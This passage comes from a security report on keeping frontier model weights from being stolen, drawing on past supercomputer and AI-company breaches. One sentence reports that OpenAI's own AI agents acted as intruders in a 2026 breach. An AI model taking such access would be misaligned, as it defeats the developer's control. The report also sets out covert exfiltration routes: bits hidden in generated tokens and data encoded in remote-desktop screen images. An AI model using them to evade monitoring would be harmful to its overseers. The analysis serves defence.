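For now, a company can't rely on confidential computing to protect the weights from a skilled attacker who controls the server. A physical cap on outbound data is cruder, but the slow cables needed to impose one are already on sale.

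### Small secrets and a drive in a pocket

A bandwidth cap protects only large files. At 1 Mbit/s, 10 MB of research code takes 80 seconds to send, and a 256-bit encryption key takes less than a millisecond. Even the attacker who hid 0.03 bits in each token could send such a key in about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* acknowledges this limit. It is a particular problem for a company that encrypts its weights, because a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key.

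Caps do nothing against sabotage. Attestation helps a little because it can show that a training run used the approved program, but not that the training data was sound.

A thief who controls the servers may also leave the weights in place, query the model himself, and take out only the answers, which are small. Redwood Research considers this potentially very damaging, but much less harmful than losing the weights, because the company can cut him off once it notices. He could in principle also use the cluster to train a smaller copy of the model, which would be quicker to send. That would tie up many accelerators for some time, and somebody would probably question it.

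A technician can carry a 2 TB drive the size of a stick of chewing gum out of the data center, however tightly the company limits its network connection. A large part of a cap's purpose is to force a thief to send someone in person, but the company then needs guards who can find the drive. OpenAI's proposal included a ban on bringing data-bearing devices into or out of the data center. Redwood suggests that staff work in groups of five who watch each other, and that guards scan everyone on the way out.

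Under Redwood's plan, only people ever leave the building. But hardware fails every day in a large cluster, and manufacturers usually want faulty parts back. The company would have to keep or destroy every broken drive and server on site, and make sure nobody marks a working drive as broken.

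## How past intruders got in, and whether logs caught them

People who hold the four views expect different intruders, from someone with a stolen password to a foreign intelligence service. They also differ in how much they rely on detection. A company that keeps access broad is counting on noticing an intruder in time, while one that disconnects its cluster has chosen not to depend on that.

Four past cases can partly test these expectations, though in none of them did an outsider reach a cluster that was training a frontier model. The two best documented are break-ins at university and government supercomputers. People log in to these machines and maintain them much as they do training clusters, but the machines hold nothing as valuable as a frontier model's weights. The other two cases come from AI companies.

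### One stolen password in San Diego

From 2003 to 2005, an intruder who called himself Stakkato broke into research computers in several countries. *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (Markoff and Bergman, 2005) reports thousands of compromised systems. *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon, 2013), a talk on security at academic computing centers, reports more than 1,000 compromised sites in 18 months.

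Researchers often have accounts at several centers, and the intruder used this to move between them. At one center he replaced the SSH program with an altered copy that recorded passwords. When a researcher used it to connect to a second center, it recorded her password for that center. He then logged in there as her, looked for a machine with an unpatched flaw, gained root and repeated the process. Stanford University's *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* (2004) describes the same progression from a stolen password to root.

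The San Diego Supercomputer Center published an unusually frank account of its own intrusion, Singer's *Tempting Fate*. *Tempting Fate* does not name the intruder, but the dates and methods match Stakkato's. In late March 2004 Singer, a security researcher at the center, received an automatic email from the machine that staff used to manage all the others. It reported an administrator's failed attempt to use root privileges. Singer telephoned and learned that the administrator had made no such attempt.

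The intruder got in with an ordinary user's password, stolen at a partner institution. He probably gained root on a workstation through a flaw that staff had patched, but the patch had not taken effect because they had not restarted the machine. From there he took over an administrator's account on the management machine. He got no further because root privileges there required separate credentials.

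The center noticed him quickly but took weeks to get rid of him. He gained root on more machines that staff had patched but not restarted. After a spokesman told the press that he had not reached the center's infrastructure, he shut down a supercomputer's login node. Several weeks after staff thought they had finished cleaning up, someone at another university found a copy of Singer's inbox. The intruder had been reading it through a misconfigured file server, and Singer had found no suspicious logins to his account. The intruder erased some users' files before staff could fix the server, and the center disconnected from the internet until the repair was complete.

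In all, he gained root on eight of several hundred machines. The center then shortened its patch cycle from about a month and prioritized restarts over keeping machines running. It also introduced two-factor authentication for administrators of its most important machines. Singer argues that a firewall would not have helped, because it would have had to admit the same connections legitimate users made.

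According to Nixon, a court later gave a 16-year-old a suspended sentence for six of the Stakkato intrusions. In 2009, US prosecutors separately charged a Swede who had been 16 at the time. The Local's *Swede indicted for NASA computer hack* (2009) lists alleged break-ins at the network equipment maker Cisco and at NASA's Advanced Supercomputing Division. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Kingdom of Sweden Accepts Request for Transfer of Prosecution* (2010) records that Sweden agreed to take over that prosecution.

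### European supercomputers in May 2020

Sixteen years later, intruders got into supercomputers across Europe through the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the security team of EGI, a federation of academic computing centers, describing an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". At that point, EGI (2020) had no evidence that the attacker had reached its own centers.

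*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives a timeline from the University of Bath, where Davenport led the response. The attack on Bath's machine, which had 400 users, began around 3 May. Bath's first warning came from other centers late on 11 May. The German center at Jülich had alerted the manufacturer Cray's German office, which told its British office, which told the national supercomputing service in Edinburgh. Bath's staff began work on the problem the next afternoon and concluded on 13 May that an intruder had compromised their machine. That morning they had discovered that the university's mail filter was treating their messages about the incident as spam.

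Another British center, Bath, found that the intruder had gained root access and left behind what was probably a tool for altering logs. Bath kept its machine offline until 22 May. It never established whether the intruder had taken anything, and it put the machine back into service without knowing which flaw he had used. Davenport thinks no patch existed for the flaw. He says people without access to classified information still don't know how the attack worked. Press reports said the attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage.

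SSH keys spread the damage because a supercomputer's administrators can see a user's public key but cannot check whether the private key, stored on another machine, has a passphrase. Edinburgh replaced every password and SSH key. Bath made everyone who had used the machine during the attack change their university password. Its next supercomputer has two sets of front-end servers, so staff can update one set while people work on the other.

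Such intrusions were common well before 2020. Nixon estimated in 2013 that 90% of incidents among academic centers came from stolen or weak SSH credentials, though he gave no case count. He also estimated that intruders who then gained root almost always used stolen root passwords or flaws that already had a patch. He concluded that the main threat was "a sixteen-year-old kid using tactics from the previous decade".

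### An engineer with permission to read the files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models, and he was authorized to read confidential documents about their hardware and software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* summarizes the original indictment, which accused him of copying more than 500 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. During the same period, he was negotiating with one Chinese startup and preparing to found another.

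Google had most of the basic protections. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* lists two-factor authentication, checks on every device, restrictions on who could read sensitive files, and logs of file transfers. It also had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network. Ding allegedly evaded this software by first changing the documents' format.

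An investigator at Google questioned Ding in December 2023, 18 months after the first upload, about a new batch of files he had sent to a second personal account. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files, and on 26 December he resigned. Three days later Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. They checked the logs from his work laptop and found hundreds of earlier uploads.

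Google's badge records falsely showed Ding entering one of its buildings that December, while he was in China. Another employee had been scanning his badge at the entrance, which investigators discovered only by checking the security cameras. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight to Beijing.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*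 (2026) reports that the government is appealing the espionage ruling. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to involving a frontier training cluster, since the stolen documents explained how Google builds and runs such clusters. The trade secrets in the case were designs, though, not model weights.

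### The OpenAI forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to two anonymous sources in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the breach did not become public until July 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that the company did not inform the FBI and that nobody thought the hacker was working for a foreign government.

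OpenAI appears never to have published how the intruder got in, how long he stayed or who noticed him. The case still illustrates RAND's warning about research ideas, since isolating the training cluster would not have protected the forum.

The intruders in OpenAI's July 2026 breach were the company's own AI agents, which need different controls from human intruders.

### What the four views would have changed

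The table gives a rough judgment of how much each view's main measure would have helped.

| Case | Basic protections | Temporary access | Isolated network | Outbound cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2004 | A great deal: restarting patched machines would probably have denied him root | Little: he gained root through flaws | Would have kept him out, along with the center's outside users | None: he read mail and deleted files |
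| European centers, 2020 | Some: a second factor would have made a copied key insufficient | Some: keys that expire within hours are less useful to steal | Would have kept the attacker out, along with outside users | Little: mining sends out very little data |
| Google, 2022–23 | Little: Google already had most of them | Little: he needed confidential files for his job | Some, if staff could read the designs only in secured rooms | None: documents are small |
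| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Unclear, without knowing the route in | Little: employees used the forum every day | None, unless the forum was also on the isolated network | None: messages are small |

The San Diego case strongly supports the argument for basic protections. Singer thinks the intruder probably would not have gained root if staff had fully patched and restarted their machines. He also listed six mistakes, and the intruder needed only one at a time. A company that relies on basic protections has to apply them correctly on every machine, including the ones it is about to retire.

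None of these intruders was trying to copy terabytes, so although a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped them, the cases are not evidence for or against caps. They also provide little evidence about state-backed intruders. Prosecutors alleged a benefit to a foreign government in only one of the four cases, Ding's, and the judge found that they had not proved it.

### Who noticed first

The automatic email in San Diego is the only alarm that clearly worked. At Stanford, users became suspicious when their last login time was wrong, according to InfoSec News' *Hackers breach supercomputer centers*. Other centers alerted Bath, and Google's investigators found most of Ding's uploads after a tip. An indictment described in Dark Reading's *Feds Bust Hacker For Selling Government Supercomputer Access* accused a group of selling root access to hacked networks between 2008 and 2011. One of the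 group's customers was an undercover FBI agent.

Logs were much more useful once somebody knew there was a problem. San Diego's central log server kept copies of events, and the intruder could not erase those copies from the machines he controlled. The investigation was harder at the University of Oslo in 2011, where an intruder had put an altered SSH program on a supercomputer's login nodes. The dates in Nixon's account suggest that it had been there for about seven weeks. The intruder had tampered with the system logs, but investigators combined what remained with separate records of network connections and traced him to the account of a user from a European astrophysics facility. They found that many of the facility's machines had been broken into as well.

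Even an immediate warning can come too late to prevent a theft. In May 2004, security specialists investigating the supercomputer break-ins watched the intruder capture passwords to Cisco's computers. They told Cisco, but the intruder took its source code before the company could respond. The same month, investigators monitored him for two days on the University of Minnesota's network. According to Markoff and Bergman, he tried to break into more than 100 places and gained root access at more than 50. Investigators alerted victims where they could.

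If a thief can copy a model in 27 minutes and an alert goes out after five, someone has 22 minutes to read the alert, decide it is real and cut the connection. Detection can replace some prevention only when another control, such as a bandwidth cap, slows the thief down.

The intruder may also be watching the investigation. Stakkato read messages between system administrators. In one of them, a graduate student at Berkeley had called him a "quaint hacker", and she suspected that he erased her files because of it. A company should therefore plan how its staff will communicate if an intruder is reading their email.

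### Twenty false alarms a day

Suppose software scores every session on a training cluster and raises an alarm when one looks hostile. The cluster has 20,000 sessions a day, and one session a year is hostile. The software flags 90% of hostile sessions and 0.1% of innocent ones. These numbers are invented, and few real systems would be this accurate.

Each day the software flags 20,000 × 0.001 = 20 innocent sessions, which makes 7,300 a year. It flags an average of 0.9 hostile sessions a year. The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore:

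P = 0.9 / (0.9 + 7,300) ≈ 1/8,100

An analyst who takes 20 minutes to check each alarm will work nearly seven hours a day and usually wait more than a year for a real one. By then she will have heard thousands of innocent explanations. Ding said he was keeping a record of his work, and explanations like that are usually true.

Catching more of the hostile sessions barely changes these odds. If the software caught 99% of them, one alarm in about 7,400 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten would help far more, making one alarm in about 800 real.

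A company can reduce false alarms by monitoring fewer sessions. The sixty administrators in the earlier example received 300 temporary grants a month, or 3,600 a year. If the company monitors only those sessions and the hostile one is among them, the same software raises 3.6 false alarms a year and 0.9 true ones, so one alarm in five is real. An intruder who gains root through a software flaw, as in San Diego, won't have a grant, but the company can also raise an alarm whenever someone has root without a grant.

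Comparing each session with its declared purpose also helps. Administrators state a reason in their requests, and the script a researcher gives the job scheduler can serve the same function. If this second check cleared 99% of the innocent sessions that the first one flagged and confirmed 80% of the hostile ones, false alarms would fall from 7,300 a year to 73, and about one alarm in 100 would be real. However, the company would then catch only 72% of hostile sessions. The improvement would also be smaller in practice, because an innocent session that fails one check, such as an engineer's improvised repair at 3 a.m., often fails the other.

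Decoy files raise few false alarms because no job needs them. A company can put a fake checkpoint with a tempting name in its storage and set an alarm for when someone opens it. Backup programs and the occasional curious employee may set it off, but anyone else who opens the file is worth investigating. Decoys work best against outsiders, who have to explore the system. The San Diego intruder, for example, tried his stolen login on one machine after another and left numerous failed attempts in the logs. An insider who knows where the real checkpoints are can ignore the decoy.

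A thief can't copy model weights without reading them, and only a few kinds of job should read a complete checkpoint, such as a training run that is restarting or a test of the model. The storage system can compare each read with the scheduler's list of jobs and raise an alarm if it doesn't match. A thief could still put a copying program inside an approved job, but would need a way to change that job's code, which other people may review.

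All these calculations assume that the software has some chance of catching each attack. If each of Ding's 500 uploads had carried an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would have been above 99%. But he allegedly disguised the files the same way each time, and software that missed the disguise once would probably keep missing it. Software with a 90% detection rate in tests may catch nine kinds of attack every time and never catch the tenth.

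### Employees who do not want to be watched

Session recordings of what employees type and open may also capture private messages or medical appointments. Managers may start using the recordings to measure productivity. Employees who worry about the safety of a model may hesitate to collect evidence or discuss their concerns if the company can replay everything they do. After a case like Ding's, security staff may also pay closer attention to colleagues who were born in China, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

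Security teams reply that they can monitor a few systems instead of people everywhere. A company that wants to protect its weights needs records of privileged sessions and of access to checkpoint storage, and neither requires reading anyone's email. It can tell employees exactly what it records, delete recordings after a fixed period unless an investigation needs them, and forbid managers to use them in performance reviews. Reviewers can work from an account number and learn the person's name only if something looks wrong. If someone steals an employee's account, the records can also protect that employee by showing that the session came from another laptop.

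Narrow monitoring also reduces false alarms, which benefits both employees and security staff. It leaves less for an intruder to find, too. A large archive of administrators' sessions would contain passwords and internal addresses that would be useful to an intruder like Stakkato.

The reply works much better for weights than for ideas. Ding took documents from Google's network, and investigators relied on his laptop's logs, his travel, and security camera footage. Monitoring only privileged sessions on a training cluster would have missed him. To catch an employee like him, a company would have to monitor the ordinary work of everyone who can read a valuable document, which at an AI developer may be most of the research staff. Some companies will decide that protecting their ideas justifies this monitoring, but they will probably lose some of the employees who have those ideas, since good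 researchers can easily find jobs elsewhere.

### Thefts that nobody discovered

The intruders in the public record were often careless or wanted attention. Stakkato sent taunting emails and shut down a supercomputer. Cryptocurrency miners use computing power, and the owners may notice the loss. Ding presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing. Someone who copied a checkpoint, removed their tools and never mentioned it would not appear in any of these accounts.

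Known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating the total number of thefts. Ten known cases would imply ten undiscovered ones if victims discover half of all thefts, but 490 if they discover one in fifty. Victims also don't always disclose what they discover. OpenAI, for example, kept the forum breach from the public for more than a year. Universities have less to lose by describing their failures, which may be one reason so much of the evidence comes from them.

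The cases are strong evidence that stolen logins and neglected patches let intruders into shared supercomputers, because this happened repeatedly and investigators reconstructed how. They do not show that such intruders are the main danger to a frontier developer. Nixon sorted the attackers he knew of into four categories and described three of them, but put a question mark next to the fourth, "Nation states".

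The gap in the record does not prove that states are already inside training clusters, either. A company can learn more about its own defenses by staging a theft. It could hire testers to copy a worthless 2 TB file out of its checkpoint storage, tell almost nobody, and measure how long the staff take to notice. Publishing the detection time would provide evidence that past intrusions cannot.

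## How far to trust contractors, cloud operators and equipment vendors

Linwei Ding worked for Google, so Google could read the logs on his laptop, check its own cameras and question him. A company can do much less to investigate someone who works for another firm. It didn't hire the technician who replaces drives in a rented data center, it doesn't manage his laptop, and it may never learn his name.

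AI companies can't do without outside suppliers and their staff. They rent machines from cloud operators and buy chips from a few manufacturers, whose engineers may be the only people able to diagnose a difficult fault. Depending on so few suppliers also weakens a buyer's bargaining position, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. A manufacturer with plenty of other customers may refuse a developer's request for unusual security terms.

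### Users, model owners and operators

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" that arises when a company runs its model on shared machines. Users have to trust others with their data, the model's owner has to trust the operator with the model, and the operator has to run code written by strangers who might attack its machines.

| Party | What it needs to protect | What it can ordinarily see or change |
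|---|---|---|
| Users | Their applications and data | Their own inputs and the model's answers |
| Model owner | The weights and algorithms | The model, the training code and often whatever users send |
| Operator | The data center, against malicious code and attacks by tenants | The hardware, firmware and network, and in a cloud also the software layer beneath the tenant's operating system |

The middle column comes from Guo and Tomlinson. The right-hand column describes a typical rented cluster without confidential computing, which is meant to stop the operator from reading a tenant's memory.

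A cluster in the middle of a training run has few outside users, so the problem of trust is mainly between the owner and the operator. The owner is more exposed, because the operator can read or alter almost anything the owner puts on the machines, and the owner can see the operator's logs only if the contract gives it that right.

Other tenants are a danger too. Guo and Tomlinson list data leaks between tenants, deliberate overloading of power or cooling, and breakouts, in which someone escapes from a container or virtual machine and gains access to the server beneath it. A developer can avoid sharing with other tenants by renting a whole cluster, but it may still receive servers that an earlier tenant tampered with. A customer with full control of a bare server can sometimes alter the firmware that starts the operating system, and those changes remain even after the system is completely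 reinstalled.

The Foundation for American Innovation found serious gaps even when a developer builds its own data center and has no outside operator or other tenants to worry about. Its main finding is that the most widely used security standards weren't designed for AI training. They don't adequately cover access to checkpoints, for example. A supplier's certificate under a general standard such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 is therefore only weak evidence that a model would be safe on the supplier's machines.

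### The computer beneath the operating system

An administrator can restart a frozen server remotely through its baseboard management controller (BMC). According to Guo and Tomlinson, the BMC can change basic settings, install firmware and control what the server boots from. It also reports temperature, power use and fan speed. Security software on the main operating system generally can't monitor the BMC's activity.

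A thief who controls a BMC can restart the server from his own disk image and read its local drives, unless the company has encrypted them and releases the key only to approved software. Restarting wipes the accelerators' memory, so he can't get the weights stored there. Planting altered firmware and waiting for the node to rejoin the training run would work better. One extra restart would attract little attention in a cluster where hardware fails every day.

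Guo and Tomlinson list four classes of weakness in these controllers, citing an analysis by the chip manufacturer Nvidia:

- Credentials can leak through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long the controller takes to respond.
- An insecure programming interface can give an attacker full remote access.
- Errors in how the controller handles memory can let an attacker run his own code on it.
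- An attacker who has taken over the controller can move from there to the server it manages.

On many servers an attacker can also move in the opposite direction, from the main operating system to the BMC. Root access is often enough to create a new BMC account through an internal connection, without knowing the BMC's password. If the BMCs can reach each other over their shared network, an intruder who began on one compute node can then attack thousands of others through their BMCs.

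The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier" for this reason. The management plane includes the BMCs and the systems that schedule work, update firmware and configure the network. The foundation recommends treating all of it as "Tier-0", the security term for systems that give an attacker control of everything else if compromised. On this view, the management network needs stronger protection than the network that carries training data.

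The management network is easier to monitor than the network connecting the accelerators. Accelerators exchange data far too quickly for ordinary inspection tools, but a baseboard management controller (BMC) sends mostly short commands and sensor readings. A company can reasonably inspect all of this traffic and raise an alarm when a BMC contacts a machine for the first time.

### Closing off the management network

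The BMCs should have no route to the internet in either direction. Vendors often want equipment to report faults to them automatically, but the company can copy the readings to a separate server and send them from there.

Administrators should be able to reach the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) only through a bastion host. Each BMC should accept connections only from the bastion host and a few management servers, not from other BMCs. The company should disable or restrict the internal connection between each BMC and its server.

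Each controller needs its own credentials. If 10,000 servers share a factory password, anyone who finds it in a leaked manual can log in to all their controllers. The company can generate a random password for every controller, keep the passwords in a secret store and change each one after someone uses it.

Firmware is the hardest part, because the company can't write its own. Manufacturers of accelerators, network cards and switches normally sign each firmware update. The signature shows who produced the update and that nobody has changed it since, but an intruder inside the manufacturer may be able to get malicious firmware signed.

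A cautious company will test an update on a few isolated machines before installing it elsewhere. It can compare the update's hash with the one other customers received, in case someone has prepared a special version for one target. It should also block older versions with known flaws. Delaying an update carries some risk, since it may fix a flaw that attackers are already using. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends vetting firmware providers and matching the update rules to the sensitivity of the environment.

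Guo and Tomlinson consider the hardware supply chain poorly secured, partly because demand for AI equipment has shortened development cycles. The laptops people connect from have the same problem. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers, among other safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

On a rented cluster, the management network belongs to the operator, so the developer can't close it off. The developer has to negotiate for notice of firmware changes, copies of the relevant logs and a right to inspect. It can also ask for servers that support attestation, so it can verify for itself which firmware they booted with.

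### Break-ins that began with a supplier

In December 2024 the US Treasury told Congress that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had accessed some of its employees' workstations and unclassified documents. The hackers had stolen a key from BeyondTrust, whose cloud service the department used for remote technical support, and used it to override the service's security and connect to the workstations.

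Strong passwords at the Treasury would have made little difference, because the remote support service existed to let technicians connect from outside. An AI company can reduce this risk by running the support gateway itself and switching it off between repairs. A key stolen from the vendor would then give no access most of the time.

The theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013 began with a refrigeration contractor. Thieves stole the contractor's login to Target's network and moved from there to the checkout systems. The contractor did not need access to card data, but the network's controls did not stop the thieves from reaching it. Training clusters also depend on cooling contractors, whom a company could easily overlook when it lists the people with access to its model.

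Other attacks don't involve a login. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, the open-source software that many companies use to train models. Attackers published a malicious package under the name torchtriton, which was also the name of a component that PyTorch needed. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's test version could receive the malicious package, which copied SSH keys and other files from their machines.

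Rules about contractors' accounts would not have stopped torchtriton. Requiring the company to test and sign all software before it runs on the cluster would have helped, and so would SSH credentials that expire within hours.

None of the three attacks targeted a frontier training cluster, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers get into one through a supplier. But they show that both a foreign state and ordinary criminals have found it worthwhile to attack a supplier first.

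### What to give an outsider

A company can't investigate every supplier's staff, but it can decide how much each of them can access. The rules below apply to vendors' engineers and short-term contractors, and most also suit a cloud operator's staff.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A named employee sponsors each outsider | Accounts that nobody remembers requesting | A sponsor who changes jobs |
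| Each person has an individual account | A whole support desk sharing one password | Someone who lends out a login anyway |
| Access covers one machine and one repair ticket | Wandering from a faulty server to a healthy one | A flaw that gives control of neighboring machines |
| The AI company approves each visit by operator staff | Unannounced logins by the cloud's engineers | Entry by a route outside the approval system |
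| An employee watches the session | Commands unrelated to the fault | Programs whose workings the employee can't see |
| The outsider uses a remote desktop that blocks file copying | Saving files on an outside laptop | Anything that appears on the screen |
| The account expires with the contract | Logins by former contractors | A contractor who moves to another project before the contract ends |

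The sponsor should understand the work and have a reason to care about the result. If a purchasing manager sponsors two hundred people he has never met, the rule achieves little. Asking sponsors to confirm every month that each person still needs access would catch most forgotten accounts, including those of contractors who have moved to other work.

Some large cloud operators let customers require their approval before the operator's staff get access, usually with exceptions for outages and legal orders. The operator's own software enforces this, so the developer still has to trust the operator. The approval mainly protects against an individual engineer acting alone and would do little to stop an operator that had decided to take the model.

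A remote desktop keeps the work on a computer inside the company's network and sends the contractor only a picture of the screen. Malware on her laptop can't copy files directly through the remote desktop, but it can record the picture and may be able to type commands.

The screen image can carry data too. Suppose a thief displays a file as a grid of black and white squares, each 10 pixels wide, on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Each image holds 192 × 108 = 20,736 squares, and each square carries one bit. At ten images a second, that is about 207 kbit/s. At that rate, a 2 TB model would take nearly two and a half years to copy, but 10 MB of research code would take less than seven minutes.

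The thief could copy data faster with smaller squares. Squares 2 pixels wide could in principle transmit the whole model in 36 days, although remote desktop compression would probably blur some of the squares. The company should therefore count remote desktop traffic toward its cap on outgoing data. Someone watching the session would also notice a screen full of flickering squares.

These rules are awkward for a contractor who works beside employees for a year. The company can instead treat him much like an employee, with a background check, a company laptop and the access his job requires. It will still know less about his other obligations than about an employee's. For example, he may have recently worked for a rival, and his employer may later send him back there.

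### Replacing a faulty accelerator

Suppose one of the eight accelerators in a server starts reporting memory errors, and the company calls the manufacturer. Under these rules, the repair might go as follows.

1. The scheduler takes the server out of the training run. Staff cut its connection to the checkpoint storage, erase the local drives and switch the machine off and on to clear the accelerators' memory.

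2. A hardware manager at the AI company acts as sponsor. He opens a ticket that names the server, the accelerator's serial number and the engineer who will examine it.

3. The engineer logs in to a remote desktop with her own account. She can run diagnostic tools on that server and can't connect to any other. The sponsor watches.

4. She wants to send the error logs to colleagues at the factory, but the remote desktop won't let her copy them. The company's staff check the logs for anything sensitive and send them for her.

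5. The tests confirm that the accelerator is faulty, and her access ends. When the replacement arrives, staff compare its serial number with the manufacturer's shipping record.

6. A technician from the data center installs it while an employee watches. He brings no phone or storage device into the room.

7. Before the server rejoins the run, the new accelerator proves its identity and reports its firmware. Staff compare both with their approved list, and check that the BMC's firmware hasn't changed during the visit. They also run calculations with known answers, because, as Guo and Tomlinson warn, many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests.

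8. The old accelerator stays on site until the company has decided whether to destroy it. A good purchase contract lets the company claim a replacement without sending the faulty part back.

The sponsor would notice if the engineer opened the wrong directory, but probably not if her diagnostic program did something it shouldn't, because the manufacturer wrote it and he can't read its code. Emptying and isolating the server in step 1 therefore protects the company more than watching the session does. A malicious program would have nothing to steal, but it could still leave malicious code in the firmware, which is why step 7 matters.

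Supervising every repair takes a manageable amount of staff time. If a cluster has 50,000 accelerators and 2% of them fail each year, the company makes 1,000 replacements a year, or about three a day. At two hours of supervision each, that is roughly one full-time job. These figures are illustrative, and a new generation of hardware might fail much more often.

The procedure also assumes that the AI company controls the building. In a rented data center, the operator's staff may carry out every step, and the company may only learn afterwards that a server was briefly unavailable.

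### Whom Anthropic counts as an insider

A dispute over Anthropic's security standard centered on how far a developer can take responsibility for its operators' staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated its ASL-3 protections. It listed the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard should stop, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees.

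A footnote to "internal employees" divided insiders into two groups. The standard covers basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but excludes sophisticated insiders, who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic calls the change a minor revision in its version history.

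Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The standard was meant partly for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried that many people would use such a model without its safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It believed the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect that risk.

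Critics thought the standard left a much larger gap at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Anthropic's models and have staff who can get to the servers. If these staff count as insiders, the exclusion may cover far more people than a reader would expect. If they don't, Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams from the companies that run its machines. The critics doubted that it could, at least if an executive at one of those companies gave a team unlimited time with the hardware. They thought such a theft unlikely, and objected mainly that Anthropic had published a commitment it might not be meeting.

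An Anthropic employee replied that the May change had put this threat outside the policy. He understood "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. He then clarified that by "sophisticated insiders" he meant people authorized to access the weights themselves. He said the policy still covered a cloud technician who could reach the machines but lacked that authorization, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people. He added that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know every detail. A colleague on the security side wrote that the ASL-3 protections applied in all of Anthropic's cloud environments, without exceptions.

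Defenders of the cloud companies also argue that physical access to a server doesn't necessarily give someone access to its data. Amazon says it designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can log in and see customers' data, and an outside review found no gaps in that claim. Critics answer that people with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections. Makers of current accelerators don't promise that their chips will withstand physical probing by a technician.

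The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the change by citing a "relatively small number of employees". That reasoning is hard to apply to the staff of three of the world's largest companies. Neither side published evidence that would settle whether anyone at those companies could have taken the weights. The policy required Anthropic to document how models on a partner's machines would meet the standard. Anthropic has also said that its cloud partners must have equivalent controls, but that doesn't prove the partners have them.

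The exclusion may save Anthropic less work than it appears to. The standard still covered criminal groups, and an obvious way for them to steal a model is to take over the account of someone with access to it. A company that can stop a criminal who has an insider's login has already built much of what it needs to stop the insider. Requiring a second person's approval, for instance, helps against both.

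Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, after a complete rewrite of the policy in February. Its main text no longer contains the list of attackers or the two definitions of insiders. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to publish updates in regular risk reports.

Anthropic also recommends stricter rules for the whole industry once models can automate AI research. Developers should then be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It also doesn't specify in them whether a cloud operator's staff count as insiders.

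The same recommendations would exempt companies from treating each other as threats to their model weights if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry. Anthropic, for example, could then spend less on guarding against Google, a competitor that also hosts its models, though it would still have to guard against Google technicians who might take bribes.

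## What restrictions cost the people who use the cluster

Watching vendors' engineers during repairs takes roughly one full-time employee at a large cluster. Restrictions on a company's own staff are a bigger burden because they affect hundreds of people every working day. Researchers wait for logins and approvals, and they find faults more slowly when they can't attach a debugger to a live job. Compartments separate them from colleagues who might have helped. Background checks and secured rooms reduce the number of people the company can hire. If nobody can get into a broken system quickly, thousands of accelerators may sit idle.

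Universities and supercomputing centers have measured the burden of logins in some detail, but the larger burdens are harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have described their approval systems without saying how long people wait or how many employees can request access to weights.

### Minutes a year for a second factor

The best measurements come from two large American universities that made multi-factor authentication mandatory in 2018. Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, analyzed more than 35 million login attempts at the University of Illinois and at Berkeley. They multiplied the number of logins by the time each method takes, from about 10 seconds for a hardware key to 21 for a phone call. By this estimate, the average user spent 22.7 minutes a year on the second factor at Illinois and 15.6 at Berkeley.

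An administrator logs in far more often than a typical professor. Logging in with a hardware key ten times a day would take her about six hours over a year of 230 working days. If one login each morning gave her a temporary key for the rest of the day, logging in would take her 37 minutes a year.

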